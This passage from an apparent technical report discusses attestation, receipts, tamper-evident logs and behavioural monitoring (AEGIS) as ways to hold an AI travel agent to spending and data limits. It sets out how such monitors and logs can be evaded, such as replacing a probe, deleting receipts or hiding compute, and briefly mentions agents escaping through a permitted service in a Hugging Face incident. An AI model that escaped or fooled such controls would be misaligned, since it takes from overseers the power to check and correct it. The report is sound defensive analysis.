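The extension added 8.3 milliseconds to a message at first and 2.4 once the host had stored the certificate. The security figures are less certain, because they assume that users read every approval request carefully and nobody tested attacks designed to get around AttestMCP. In a separate comparison, asking the user reduced attacks between servers to 31.7%, while a complete ban on passing data between servers reduced them to 8.7%. The table's figure for AttestMCP matches the one for the ban, although AttestMCP asks the user by default. Under the ban, agents completed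 61.8% of their tasks, compared with 94.2% without restrictions.

AttestMCP's design contains no hardware measurement, although Forough and colleagues describe it as TEE-backed. A certificate confirms that an authority approved the server's name and capabilities, but it doesn't identify the software the server runs. A flight search server could therefore obtain a valid certificate and still list sponsors' flights first. To close this gap, the server would also have to attest its software in a TEE.

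*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) proposes a narrower scheme that lets a host decide which servers it admits and which of their tools an agent may use, without any change to MCP. Metere developed it so that his company's agent could use Google's mail and calendar servers safely. The flight agent's wrapper could apply the same idea by allowing a travel service's "search" function and blocking "book". This limits which requests the agent can make, but not what the server does with them.

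### Passing a limit on to another agent

Unlike a tool, which carries out a specific call, another agent receives a task and decides how to do it. Suppose the flight cost 420 euros, which leaves 80 euros under L2, and the flight agent asks the rail agent to book and pay for the train. The rail agent has its own wrapper in its own TEE. Before sending the order, the flight agent's wrapper checks the rail wrapper's attestation and confirms that the platform has approved that wrapper's measurement.

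This shows which program will receive the order, but the program also has to learn what limit applies. The flight agent's wrapper therefore signs an order that binds four things together:

| Part of the order | Example | What could happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The key from the flight wrapper's attestation | Anyone could send orders in the flight agent's name |
| Task | One train ticket to the airport on 12 May | The rail agent could spend the money on a hotel |
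| Policy | At most 80 euros, no passport data, no further delegation | The rail agent could apply its own limit of 500 euros |
| Time | A nonce and an expiry time | Someone could send the order again and buy a second ticket |

The rail wrapper must check all four before it pays, and the platform's reviewer must have confirmed this in the wrapper's code. The wrapper then signs the result together with a hash of the order, so the flight agent can match the ticket to the task. A signature is better here than the message codes in AttestMCP, because both sides know the key for such a code and neither can prove to the platform that the other wrote a message.

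The flight agent's wrapper also has to subtract the 80 euros from its own budget before it sends the order. Otherwise the two agents could each spend the same 80 euros, just as several copies of the flight agent can each spend the full daily limit.

If the policy allowed further delegation, the rail agent could pass part of the task to a taxi agent. The taxi agent's order would have to include the earlier one and could only tighten its limits, for example from 80 euros to 30. The user would also need a reason to trust the taxi agent's software. The flight agent would have checked the rail agent, and the rail agent would have checked the taxi agent, but the flight and rail agents might accept different measurements. The user could rely on the rail agent's approval only if its wrapper applied the same list of approved software or if the user could check the taxi agent's attestation directly.

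In a May 2026 survey, Forough and colleagues call this one of the more basic open problems. They write that existing attestation is mainly designed for one verifier and one TEE, and that nobody has proposed a complete method for chains of agents. Such a method would need to cover the software at each step, the origin and age of each result, the scope of the delegated task and the withdrawal of permissions. Neither MCP nor A2A, a common protocol for delegating tasks between agents, has attestation built in. None of the seven systems the survey compares fully ensures that orders and results are fresh.

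They also describe a problem that better protocols would not solve. Agents usually pass on the user's wishes in ordinary language, and every agent in the chain can misread or change them. An order can specify a price of exactly 80 euros, but "a convenient train at a fair price" lets the rail agent choose the company that pays it commission. L5 can therefore fail at the second agent even if the first is neutral.

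Until such a method exists, the flight agent's developer can avoid most of the problem by not letting the rail agent pay. The rail agent would only suggest a train, and the flight agent's wrapper would buy the ticket through the payment provider it uses for the flight. The rail agent would need no attestation for L2 and would never receive the card or the passport number. But this limits which companies the developer can work with, because some rail agents may sell tickets only through their own checkout.

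## Showing that limits stayed in force over time

Suppose the flight agent's wrapper starts on Monday and the platform accepts its report. A user who books on Thursday relies on software that has been running for three days, but the measurement describes only what the machine loaded on Monday.

### What can change after the start

| What changes | Example | Does a new report show it? |
|---|---|---|
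| Settings | The developer adds an address to the list in L1 | Only if the wrapper records the change |
| Secret agent | The developer loads a new prompt | Only if the wrapper includes a commitment to the prompt |
| Tools | The flight search adds a "book" function | Only if the wrapper hashes the list of functions |
| Memory | An attacker uses a bug to change 500 to 5,000 | No |
| Knowledge about the wrapper | A researcher finds a flaw in the approved version | No, the measurement stays the same |

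A fresh nonce proves that a report is new, but the hardware still signs the measurement taken at launch. Gloria Z points out that an attacker who takes over the kernel after launch can replace shared libraries or alter configuration files. The platform would still receive the same launch measurement, c915, after such changes.

The wrapper can record planned changes. Before it accepts a new prompt or address list, it extends one of the registers that Intel TDX provides for events after startup. It cannot undo this entry, so the next report shows that something changed. Locking the settings and the prompt at startup and restarting the wrapper for every change is simpler. Tinfoil, a company that runs language models in confidential virtual machines, uses a small startup program for a similar purpose. According to Gloria Z, this program runs first, enforces a measured configuration file and adds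 the results of its checks to the signed report.

An attacker who overwrites memory does not extend any register. Restarting from the measured image every night would remove the attacker, but they could use the same bug again the next morning.

### Re-attesting every hour

Asking for a new report every hour mainly helps when the platform no longer trusts a version. In this example, the verifier downloads the list of approved measurements every 30 minutes, and the payment service accepts an attestation result for one hour:

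| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The verifier downloads the list, which includes c915 |
| 10:01 | The platform learns of a flaw and removes c915 from the list |
| 10:29 | The agent attests; the verifier still has the old list and accepts c915 |
| 10:30 | The verifier downloads the new list |
| 11:29 | The agent attests again, and the verifier rejects c915 |

The withdrawn version can act for 88 minutes. At 100 bookings an hour, that is about 147 bookings. The longest possible time is

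E = R + V + S

where R is the time between downloads of the list, V is how long a result stays valid, and S is how long an open session or access key keeps working after that.

| R | V | S | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 0 | 90 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 60 minutes | 24 hours | 25.5 hours |
| 30 minutes | 5 minutes | 0 | 35 minutes |
| 1 minute | 5 minutes | 0 | 6 minutes |

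Hourly attestation is nearly useless if the agent holds an access key that works for a day, so the platform should fix S first. Shortening V adds little computing time. Creating a signed document took 98 milliseconds in the OpenClaw enclave, so a report every five minutes would take about 28 seconds a day. But with a short V, the agent has to stop working if the verifier is down for more than a few minutes.

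These times start only when the platform withdraws the version. AMD released one of its firmware updates four months before it described the flaw, and more frequent attestation does not shorten that period. Gloria Z recommends treating machines on the old firmware as insecure as soon as a flaw becomes known. Setting every approved measurement to expire, as Meta does after three weeks for WhatsApp, also removes old versions that nobody remembers to withdraw.

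### A receipt for each answer

Re-attestation shows the platform which software is running now, but a user who complains in June about a recommendation from May needs evidence about that recommendation. A receipt provides this evidence by binding the recommendation to the attested software that produced it.

Tsyrulnikov (2026), in *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)*, proposes a format for such receipts. The wrapper creates one for each answer from the model and signs it with a key that it generated inside the TEE. A receipt has 16 required fields and two optional ones. The most important ones could look like this for the flight agent, with shortened hashes:

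| Field | Example | How an outsider can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurements | c915 | Compare them with the attestation document |
| Hash of the attestation document | 70fe | Obtain the document and hash it |
| Model hash | 2b6d | Compare it with the hash of the tested model |
| Request and response hashes | 91aa, e07c | Hash the saved request and response |
| Policy version | "limits-2026.05" | Not possible |
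| Time | 12 May, 14:03:20 | Not possible |
| Counter | 4817 | Not possible |
| Nonce (optional) | 5d30 | Only the party that chose the nonce can check it |

The signature after these fields proves that the wrapper wrote them, but not that they are true. Anyone who wants evidence about the TEE also has to check the attestation document, which must contain the public key that verifies the signature. Otherwise an attacker who has stolen the signing key could pair it with a document from another machine.

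AIR has no field for a hash of the policy, only one for a version name that the developer chooses. The developer could raise the limit in L2 to 5,000 euros and leave the version name "limits-2026.05" unchanged. Verifiers must reject receipts with unknown fields, so the developer cannot add a field for the hash. However, the version field holds free text, so the wrapper could write the hash there. A reviewer would then have to confirm that the wrapper calculates the hash from the limits it enforces.

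The request hash also works poorly for an agent whose prompt is secret. If the hash covers everything the model receives, the user cannot recalculate it without the prompt. Tsyrulnikov suggests separate hashes for the user's input, the system prompt and the tool calls in a future version. The current version does not link receipts, so a booking with ten model calls produces ten separate receipts and none for the payment.

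The attestation document is usually created when the software starts, so the receipt for Thursday's booking may refer to a document from Monday. Together they prove that a key from the approved wrapper signed the receipt, but not when the model produced the answer. The time on the receipt comes from the wrapper's clock, and an AWS Nitro Enclave gets its time from the host.

#### Status at the IETF

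AIR is a draft that the IETF lists as work in progress, not a standard. Tsyrulnikov, of the company Cyntrisec, submitted it under his own name. The first version appeared in March 2026, and the latest version found is dated 5 July and expires on 6 January 2027. The IETF has posted an intellectual-property disclosure that he filed in March, so a platform should check the licence terms before adopting the format.

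The July version makes weaker claims than the first. Tsyrulnikov called his company's software "deployment-validated" in March but a demonstration in July. So far, the complete check, from the signature to the measurements, works only on AWS Nitro Enclaves. On Intel TDX, the receipt and the signing key still refer to different attestation documents. Receipts never cover a graphics processor.

Several other formats compete with AIR. *AI Attestation Receipts* (2026), another draft, lists AIR and two other formats for signed records. A platform that adopts receipts now will probably have to change formats later.

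### Logs that expose changes

A developer who keeps the receipts can delete an unfavorable one. AIR numbers its receipts with a counter, but this offers little protection. In March, Tsyrulnikov wrote that gaps in the numbers indicate missing receipts. The July version calls the counter informational, because it resets after a restart and a compromised wrapper can write any number. A developer could delete the last five receipts before a restart without leaving a gap.

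In a hash-chained log, as in a measurement register, each new value is a hash of the previous value and the newest entry, so altering any entry changes the final value. Suppose the log contains payments of 180, 240 and 80 euros, and the developer deletes the second. The developer can then recalculate the chain, and only someone who has kept the old final value will notice. The wrapper should therefore regularly send the latest value to the platform or another outsider.

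A public transparency log lets anyone make this comparison. It arranges the hashes in a tree, where each node is the hash of the two below it, and publishes the value at the top. For a log of a million entries, about 20 hashes are enough to prove that it contains a particular entry. The operator can also prove that a new tree contains everything in the old one.

If the user's app accepts only logged software, as WhatsApp does, such a log can also expose a version that the developer serves to just one user. The log won't expose that version if nobody monitors it, or if its operator shows that user a different tree. Users and independent monitors can detect the different tree by comparing the hashes at the top of the trees they were shown.

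### Actions that never reach the log

A log that records 99 payments accurately may still omit a hundredth. A draft at the IETF on records of agents' actions requires that outsiders be able to detect omissions, and identifies operators' ability to change the logs they control as a problem. Tsyrulnikov notes that a transparency service can confirm the order of the receipts it gets, but cannot detect a receipt that nobody submitted.

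To close this gap for payments, the entry has to come before the action:

1. The wrapper sends the log an entry for a payment of 240 euros.
2. The log stores the entry and returns a signed confirmation.
3. The wrapper sends the payment and the confirmation to the payment service.
4. The payment service checks that they match and that nobody has used the confirmation before, and then pays.

The check in step 4 makes the log complete even if the developer runs an unapproved copy of the agent, provided every payment service the agent can use performs it. Without this check, completeness depends on the wrapper. The log may contain payments that failed after step 2, so the wrapper should later record whether each payment succeeded. Each payment has to wait for the log, and the agent cannot pay while the log is down.

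This doesn't work for L3, because an advertiser who buys passport numbers will not ask for a confirmation. The wrapper can block any message it hasn't logged, but only if the message passes through the wrapper. Gloria Z describes the same gap in data centres, where the host can start a second, unmonitored virtual machine that the attested one has no information about.

She also describes a possible check in which all encrypted traffic leaves through a gateway, an auditor picks packets there at random, and the operator has to show that each belongs to a logged computation. If 1% of the packets did not belong to one, an auditor who checked 300 independent packets would have about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of missing them all. The auditor must be sure that traffic has no other way out of the building, which is realistic for a data centre under a treaty but excessive for a travel start-up.

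### TRACE

TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation, and Compliance Evidence) is an attempt to combine such evidence in one signed record. OPAQUE, a company that sells confidential computing for AI, introduced it in June 2026. On 25 August, the Linux Foundation (2026) announced that OPAQUE had contributed it, and named AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute as co-developers. OPAQUE's Chief Platform Officer, Imran Siddique, leads the work, according to the company (OPAQUE, 2026).

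The project page, *TRACE v0.1* (2026), contains a sample record for a payment agent. Much of it follows existing standards:

| What the record contains | Standard |
|---|---|
| Overall format and signing key | EAT, an IETF format for attestation claims |
| The agent's identity | SPIFFE |
| Model name, version and hash of the weights | SPDX or CycloneDX |
| How the software was built | SLSA |
| Hash and number of the tool calls | MCP or A2A |
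| The verifier's judgement | EAR |
| Link to a transparency log | SCITT |

The record also contains the hardware measurement, the class of data (such as "confidential") and a hash of the policy. The policy hash gives the record an advantage over AIR for L1 to L4, because the platform can compare it with the hash of the limits it approved.

The project page claims that every field is independently verifiable. This is doubtful for the data class field, since a signature cannot prove that the classification is correct. If the flight agent runs on a rented model, the developer also has no weights to hash and can only repeat what the provider reports.

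A TRACE record covers only what the attested software observed and recorded, so OPAQUE's chief executive, Aaron Fulkerson, goes too far when he says that TRACE can "prove what [AI agents] actually did". OPAQUE cites the Hugging Face incident as an example of why such evidence is needed. A TRACE record could have shown which policy was in force during that incident, but the agents escaped through a service that the policy permitted.

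There is little evidence so far that TRACE is being used. OPAQUE reports more than 135,000 downloads of the library in ten weeks, but automated systems can download a library many times, and OPAQUE's announcement names no customer that uses TRACE for live agents. The project offers a public registry and a program that enforces policies on tool calls. It describes version 0.1 as a developer preview that may change in ways that break compatibility.

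It is also unclear who will do the technical work. OPAQUE's announcement and Help Net Security's *Linux Foundation takes on TRACE* name the Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, as host, but Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports that OPAQUE and the Linux Foundation later removed every mention of it from their statements.

### AEGIS: attesting behaviour

A measurement identifies the program that a machine loaded. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes AEGIS, a system that instead attests what an agent does while it runs. AEGIS protects supercomputers, where many researchers share disks and machines. It is designed to stop an agent with valid access rights from sending data to an attacker after reading a planted instruction.

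AEGIS works as follows:

1. Each agent receives a profile of permitted files, network addresses, tools and data volumes. A user writes it, or a language model derives it from the task. AEGIS ties the profile to the agent's job.
2. A probe in the operating system's kernel records which files the agent opens, which programs it starts, where it connects and how much data it transfers.
3. Every second, a program on the machine signs these records and sends them to a central verifier.
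4. The verifier compares them with the profile and with the records of other agents. For example, it raises an alarm if one agent writes a file and another reads it shortly afterwards without permission to share data.
5. Depending on the severity, AEGIS slows the agent down, blocks its files, or suspends or ends its job.

The verifier stores its decisions in a hash-chained log.

Li and colleagues ran four types of attack three times each on a real machine. AEGIS detected all of them, typically after half a second, because it checked once a second and the attacks began midway between checks. By then, the agents had typically sent between 50 and 519 bytes. A passport number has about nine characters, so AEGIS would have detected a breach of L3 but not prevented it. Checking every 100 milliseconds reduced the delay to 50 milliseconds, and the verifier still used less than 0.5% of the processor.

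AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. If these were independent, the 95% upper bound on the false alarm rate is still about 7%, or 70 alarms in 1,000 harmless actions. The attack tests are also small, and the researchers wrote both the attacks and the rules. When they removed one of four specialised checks in a simulation, AEGIS missed exactly the attack that check was meant for, so an unanticipated attack could get through.

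For the flight agent, behavioural evidence would help where the launch measurement is weakest. If an attacker changed the wrapper's memory after launch and made it contact an advertiser, the launch measurement would stay the same, but the probe would record the new address. Behavioural evidence would also work with a secret prompt that changes every day. But the probe does not read the amount of an encrypted payment or evaluate a recommendation, so it would help with L1 but not L2 or L5.

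AEGIS also assumes that the kernel, the probe and the job scheduler can be trusted. This is reasonable for a university that monitors its own computers, but the flight agent's developer could replace the probe with one that always reports good behaviour. The probe and the kernel would have to be part of the measured image, so that ordinary attestation shows which software collected the records.

### What the records reveal

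Receipts and logs can expose the people they are supposed to protect. Hashes hide long texts well but not short, predictable ones. If a request consists only of one of 500 destinations and one of 365 dates, there are 182,500 possibilities. In Tsyrulnikov's measurements, one hash took less than a microsecond, so an observer could try them all in about a fifth of a second.

The wrapper can prevent this by adding a secret salt to each request before hashing it, as with the commitment to the prompt. It then has to give the salt to the user, who needs it to check the receipt.

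Receipts also reveal information about the developer. If two receipts from the same hour have counter values of 4,817 and 5,117, a competitor can estimate that the agent produced 300 answers between them. The model hash shows when the developer changes models, and anyone can compare it with the hashes of public models. All receipts with the same signing key come from the same wrapper, so an observer can link them. Tsyrulnikov suggests using different keys for different recipients, each with its own attestation, and allows a constant value in place of the counter.

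A platform could also misuse its position to demand more information than it needs. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) calls this a coercive use of attestation. It says attestation can expose measurements, stable identifiers and details about manufacturers, among other things. The developer can reduce this risk with the passport model, in which the platform sees only the verifier's result.

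Some auditors will want more than hashes. *Verifiable Agent Conversation Records* (Birkholz, Heldt and Steele, 2026) proposes a format for recording an agent's messages, tool calls and reasoning. Such a record would help auditors investigate a complaint about L5, but a complete one could also contain the user's travel plans and parts of the secret prompt.

With selective disclosure, the wrapper hashes each part of the record with its own salt and signs the combined hashes. The payment service receives only the amount, the date, their salts and the hashes of the other parts, which is enough to check that the amount and date belong to the signed record. An auditor can receive the recommendation and the list of flights without the passenger's name.

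The public log needs only a hash of each signed record, but the time of each entry still shows when somebody booked. The developer could hide this by submitting entries in hourly batches, but the payment service could not then require a confirmation from the log before each payment. For payments, the platform could run a private log that confirms entries immediately and publish only its combined hash once an hour.

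## How a platform turns proof into permission

Receipts and logs help the platform after something has gone wrong. The platform can also use attestation beforehand, by giving the flight agent access to saved cards and user accounts only while an approved wrapper is running. In the IETF architecture, a relying party likewise treats a machine as non-compliant by default until it receives a valid attestation result that satisfies its policy.

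### Admitting the flight agent

Agents usually get access more simply, with an API key, which is a long password that a program sends with its requests. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a survey of identity schemes for agents, cites a finding that 45.6% of organisations run their agents on shared API keys. If the flight agent's developer holds a key for the payment service, the developer can give it to any software, including an agent without limits.

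The platform therefore has to give access to the wrapper and not to the developer:

1. The platform publishes its admission policy. This contains the accepted measurement c915, the minimum firmware version, the permitted cloud companies and, if an auditor has tested the agent for L5, the commitment to the tested prompt.
2. The developer starts the wrapper, which generates a key pair inside the TEE.
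3. The wrapper gets a nonce from the platform's key service and returns a report with the nonce and the hash of its public key.
4. The key service compares the report with the policy. If everything matches, it signs a credential, which is a permission that names the wrapper's public key, one service, the permitted actions and an expiry time five minutes later.
5. The wrapper sends the credential with each payment request and signs the request with its private key. The payment service checks both signatures and the expiry time.
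6. Shortly before the credential expires, the wrapper attests again. If the platform has withdrawn c915 in the meantime, the key service refuses, and the agent can make no more payments once the old credential runs out.

A developer who copies the credential cannot use it elsewhere, because the private key never leaves the TEE. The wrapper needs a separate credential for the airline, so a mistake in the payment service's checks does not give access to the airline's booking system. The payment service has to check the expiry time against its own clock, since the host may control the wrapper's clock.

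A platform with thousands of agents could send them all the same new number every minute instead of exchanging a nonce with each one. The IETF calls this number an epoch ID. But an attacker who delays epoch IDs can make the key service accept old evidence as fresh, so nonces are better for an agent that handles payments.

### Releasing a key to an approved enclave

Amazon's key management service already makes decisions like the one in step 4. AWS's *Condition keys for Nitro Enclaves* describes a rule that lets an enclave decrypt data only if it presents a valid attestation document and the hash of its image matches the one in the rule. The platform could encrypt the payment service's API key under such a rule and give the developer the encrypted copy, which only the approved wrapper could decrypt.

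The platform has to own the decryption key, because anyone who can edit the rule can replace the hash. To withdraw permission, the platform must change the rule and the payment service must replace the API key, because a wrapper that has already decrypted the API key still has it in memory. Short-lived credentials avoid this problem.

A key service can also release a credential to the wrong program. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* describes a system that runs many containers (packaged programs) in one confidential virtual machine. The measurement covers the machine at launch but not the containers, which start later, so two containers with different software have the same attestation. If the flight agent's wrapper shared such a machine with an unrestricted agent, either could obtain the credential. Confidential AI, which sells this system,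 therefore had to add a separate identity for each workload. The flight agent's developer can avoid the problem more easily by including the wrapper in the measured image and running nothing else on the machine.

Developers can use key release to protect their own secrets too. Gloria Z recommends that a model's owner release the decryption key for the weights only after checking the attestation. The developer of the flight agent could do the same with the agent's prompt, so that the cloud company never holds a readable copy.

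### What the user's own software can check

An app on the user's phone can do much of what the key service does. It can check the certificates, the nonce and the connection's key, and look up the measurement in a public log. After the booking, it can check the receipt.

The user still has to take several things from the platform:

- a competent person has read the code behind c915
- the platform withdraws versions with known flaws
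- the payment service really refuses requests without a credential.

If the user books through the developer's website, the developer supplies the page that checks the attestation and can make it show a green tick whatever the server runs. The check should therefore run in the platform's app or in a browser extension from someone other than the developer.

### What a platform cannot withhold

Refusing a credential only stops the agent from using things that the platform or its partners control:

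| What the agent wants | Who controls it | What a refused agent can still do |
|---|---|---|
| A place in the listing | Platform | Find users through its own website |
| Cards saved with the platform | Platform | Ask users to type in their card details |
| Payments | Payment service | Use another payment service |
| Tickets | Airline | Book on the airline's public website |
| Passport numbers it already has | Nobody | Keep or sell them |

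Admission also applies only to the copy that attested. Otsuka and colleagues point out that agents are easy to copy and that nobody can limit an agent to one copy without tying it to hardware. The developer is free to run an unattested copy for customers of its own website, as long as it does not present that copy as the verified one.

An unattested copy can also use the attested one. Suppose it opens 100 accounts on the platform, enters the same stolen card in each and asks the attested agent to book flights. The wrapper allows 500 euros a day per user, so the card's owner could lose 50,000 euros in a day even though L2 holds for every account. To prevent this, the payment service has to count spending per card, or the platform has to verify who its users are.

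People can get around the limits too. An employee of the developer could read the agent's recommendation and order the ticket by telephone. That payment would not pass through any wrapper, and the attestation would still be correct.

#### Why one attestation does not account for a machine

Gloria Z examines the same gap on a much larger scale. She wrote her June 2026 essay during a governance fellowship at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has proposed an international treaty limiting AI development. In her case, the hidden software runs on the same hardware in a second virtual machine that the attested one cannot detect.

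Her example is a data centre with 10,000 graphics processors, each performing 10^15 operations per second. If the operator hides 1% of this capacity, it has 10^17 operations per second for secret work. MIRI's proposed treaty has a strict threshold of 10^24 operations, which the hidden processors would reach in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. Valid attestations for the other 99% would not reveal the secret work.

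Inspectors would need other evidence to account for the whole data centre. They could measure power consumption and network traffic, whose patterns differ between training a model and only running one. They could also require a processor to complete a calculation with a declared model's weights before a short deadline. The processor can meet the deadline only if the weights are already in its fast memory, which makes it harder to keep a different model there. Gloria Z lists accounting for the whole data centre among the problems that have no settled design.

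An unattested copy of the flight agent is a problem for the travel platform mainly if the copy can reach users' cards and accounts, and the platform can refuse it that access. A treaty inspector is in a weaker position because the inspected state already owns the processors and can use them without a credential from anyone else.

### Who decides which wrappers count

Whoever puts c915 on the list decides who can do business on the platform. The IETF draft *RATS Endorsements* (2026) says that a supplier of reference values may suggest how to compare them, but the verifier's owner decides which evidence to accept, and the relying party's owner decides which results to accept. The payment service could therefore refuse a wrapper that the platform has approved.

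The platform is the obvious choice to make the decision because it receives the complaints and can withdraw a version within minutes. But it earns money from listings and may run a competing agent. A standards body could maintain one list for many platforms, so that developers need only one review, but a committee is too slow to respond to a newly discovered flaw. Independent auditors have the expertise to connect a measurement to the code behind it, but they depend on the developers who pay them. Few users can judge code, but they could choose a consumer organisation and have their app follow its list.

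It makes sense for a standards body to define what a wrapper must do, for auditors to confirm which measurements meet that definition, and for the platform to handle urgent withdrawals.

Some software leaves the whole decision to the organisation that installs it. Microsoft's documentation for the Agent Governance Toolkit, an open-source set of controls for agents, maps the toolkit's parts to the IETF's roles. The agent's evidence is a signed answer to a challenge, and the reference values come from the toolkit's own policy definitions. This is enough for a company supervising its own agents, but an outsider learns only that an agent meets the company's own rules.

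Publishing the list can show attackers how the defences work, which is why the IETF recommends paying attention to the confidentiality of policies and reference values. But developers need to know the rules to follow them, so the platform could publish the measurements and limits and keep its test questions secret.

### Costs for small developers and incentives for weak checks

A developer with its own wrapper has to pay for a review of each version, on top of the higher hosting costs. If a review costs 5,000 euros and the wrapper changes four times a year, the developer pays 20,000 euros a year for reviews, however many tickets it sells.

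The platform can reduce this cost by publishing a standard wrapper into which developers load only their secret prompts. If 20 developers share it, each pays 1,000 euros a year. But a flaw in the wrapper affects all 20 agents, and a developer who needs another tool has to wait for the platform to add it.

The platform also has a reason to approve weak guardrails. It loses income with every agent it refuses, while users see the same "verified" label whichever guardrail an agent uses. It could approve a guardrail that misses as much as Llama Guard did, and every proof would still be genuine. Checks can also become a formality without any bad intentions. Gloria Z mentions neglected updates, ignored key revocations and empty signature checks, and writes that if she were an attacker, she would probably look for these lapses first.

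The platform could publish the limits and test results for every approved wrapper, including the share of cases its guardrail missed. But giving a say to whoever bears the losses would probably help more. If the payment service has to refund users when an agent overspends, it has a good reason to keep its own, stricter list of approved wrappers.

### The objection that attestation excludes lawful software

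A platform that can keep out dangerous agents can also keep out harmless ones. Critics raised the same objection in a dispute about personal computers, long before AI agents existed.

Microsoft, Intel, IBM, HP and AMD formed the Trusted Computing Group to promote a standard for more secure PCs, which included remote attestation. The security researcher Ross Anderson (2003), in *`Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions*, called the group's definition of security controversial. In an earlier version, *TCPA / Palladium Frequently Asked Questions*, he warned that software companies could lock in their users and that music publishers could change the rules for their songs remotely and at will.

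In *Trusted Computing*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, Schoen (2003) argued that the technology let third parties enforce policies on a PC against its owner's wishes. Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, described how a service could use it commercially by refusing to work with any program it had not chosen, which would hinder competition. EFF (2004) also warned of threats to competition and interoperability. Owners could decline to attest, but the Canadian consumer group PIAC (2014) pointed out that they might then be unable to use certain servers or complete certain transactions.

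The dispute returned in May 2023, when *Intent to Prototype* (Wiser, 2023) announced Web Environment Integrity, a Google proposal that would have let websites request a signed statement about a visitor's device and browser. In *WEI?*, EFF conceded some truth in the claimed benefits, such as less advertising fraud and fewer cheats in online games. But it expected websites to block browsers and operating systems they had not approved, which would also make it harder for new browsers to compete.

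To guard against this, Google was considering having Chrome withhold the statement on a small percentage of devices, so that any website requiring it would lose some ordinary Chrome users. EFF replied that many websites would accept that loss. It also saw a conflict of interest, because Google would set the percentage and its advertising business would profit from keeping it low.

Google (2023) announced in November that the Chrome team was no longer considering the proposal for the open web. It planned a narrower version instead, for video and audio embedded in Android apps. App developers could still use attestation on phones through other Google services.

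### How far the objection applies to agents

In both disputes, the machine that had to attest belonged to the user. The flight agent runs on a server that its developer owns or rents, and the developer wants access to other people's money. EFF accepts that attestation may have a place in distributed systems, such as when a manufacturer checks its voting machines in the field. The flight agent's server is more like those voting machines than like a home computer.

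The objection is much stronger when a user runs an open-source agent on her own laptop and pays with her own card. A platform that admits only attested wrappers at approved cloud companies would exclude her, even though only she could lose money. The objection is also strong when the platform sells its own flight agent, because it could delay a competitor's approval. That conflict of interest would resemble the one EFF saw at Google.

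The platform should therefore require attestation only for access to other people's cards and passport data, and not for looking up prices. Payment limits such as L2 and L4 need no attestation if the payment provider enforces them.

#### Owner override and anonymous attestation

Schoen's remedy for PCs was an "owner override", which would let the owner make the computer attest to software that it was not running. Services could then no longer use a program's measurement to reject it. Princeton CITP's *Fixing Trusted Computing* concluded that this would largely restore owners' control and preserve most of the security benefits. Owners could still find out whether somebody had altered their computer. Schoen reported in *Give TCPA an Owner Override* that the companies in the group had so far resisted the idea.

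An override would make sense on the user's laptop, but on the flight agent's server it would let the developer produce a report with the measurement c915 while running anything it liked.

Direct Anonymous Attestation addresses privacy by letting a machine prove, with a special kind of signature, that it belongs to a large set of genuine machines without revealing which one it is. Services therefore cannot use the attestation to recognise the same machine again. They can still exclude an agent based on its software, which the report identifies. The method also hides where the agent runs, unless the set contains only machines from one approved cloud company.

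A verifier can also reveal less about the software. Google designed its narrower Android service to return a simple verdict without user or device identifiers, and apps may leave out their names. The flight agent's verifier could tell the airline only that an approved wrapper is running, so the airline couldn't use the attestation to favour one developer's wrapper over another's.

#### Several verifiers, open criteria and appeal

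If a single verifier decides, its mistakes and grudges are final. The platform could appoint three. Suppose each wrongly approves 5% of bad wrappers and wrongly refuses 5% of good ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Approvals needed | Bad wrapper gets in | Good wrapper stays out |
|---|---|---|
| One of three | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| Two of three | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| All three | 0.01% | 14.3% |

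Requiring two approvals is the best compromise here because no single verifier can exclude a developer, and finding one lenient verifier isn't enough to get approved. The real figures would be worse, because reviewers who read the same code tend to miss the same mistakes.

Open criteria would describe what a wrapper must do, such as blocking every address not on the list, without naming particular products. A developer could then write a new wrapper and show that it qualifies. If the platform refused it anyway, the developer could dispute the refusal on specific grounds.

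Appeals matter more when credentials last only five minutes, because the platform can quickly stop a dangerous version of an agent or ruin a competitor. The platform should withdraw credentials immediately only for security flaws, give its reasons and let an outsider review the decision within days. It should give developers notice of other rule changes. These safeguards depend on the platform's willingness to bind itself, and a dominant platform may have little reason to do so unless a law or contract forces it.

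### What exists in 2026

Some of the necessary parts are in use. AWS offers key release for enclaves as a regular service, and Apple and WhatsApp use attestation in production for their private AI services. Otsuka and colleagues consider SPIFFE, a standard for short-lived certificates that identify running programs, the most mature way to authenticate agents. HashiCorp supports it in Vault, its product for managing passwords and keys. However, a SPIFFE certificate only identifies a process and does not guarantee what that process will do. None of these systems is a marketplace that admits other companies' agents based on attestation.

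Agent Manifest is closer to what the platform needs, but it is at an early stage. OPAQUE (2026) released it as open-source software in June. According to its project page, *Agent Manifest SDK*, a manifest is a signed document that covers ten items, including the system prompt, policy, tools, model and human approvals. It has an expiry date, and the issuer can revoke it. A verifier compares the hashes in the manifest with the expected ones and gets a result such as "valid", "mismatch", "expired" or "revoked".

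For a rented model, the manifest contains the provider's version name instead of a hash, so the platform could not use it to detect a substitution. The software can also run without hardware attestation, so the platform would have to require a higher level. The project ranks AMD and Intel machines at level 2 and OPAQUE's product at level 3. That ranking is a reason for caution because OPAQUE sells the level 3 product.

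OPAQUE claims that an altered agent can no longer pass for an approved one. This holds only if the verifier has the right hashes and the attested software uses the listed prompt and policy. The company mentions "active engagements" with large firms but does not name them. In July, OPAQUE (2026) expected to hand Agent Manifest to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, in the coming months. TRACE has already moved to the Linux Foundation, but version 0.1 is still a preview.

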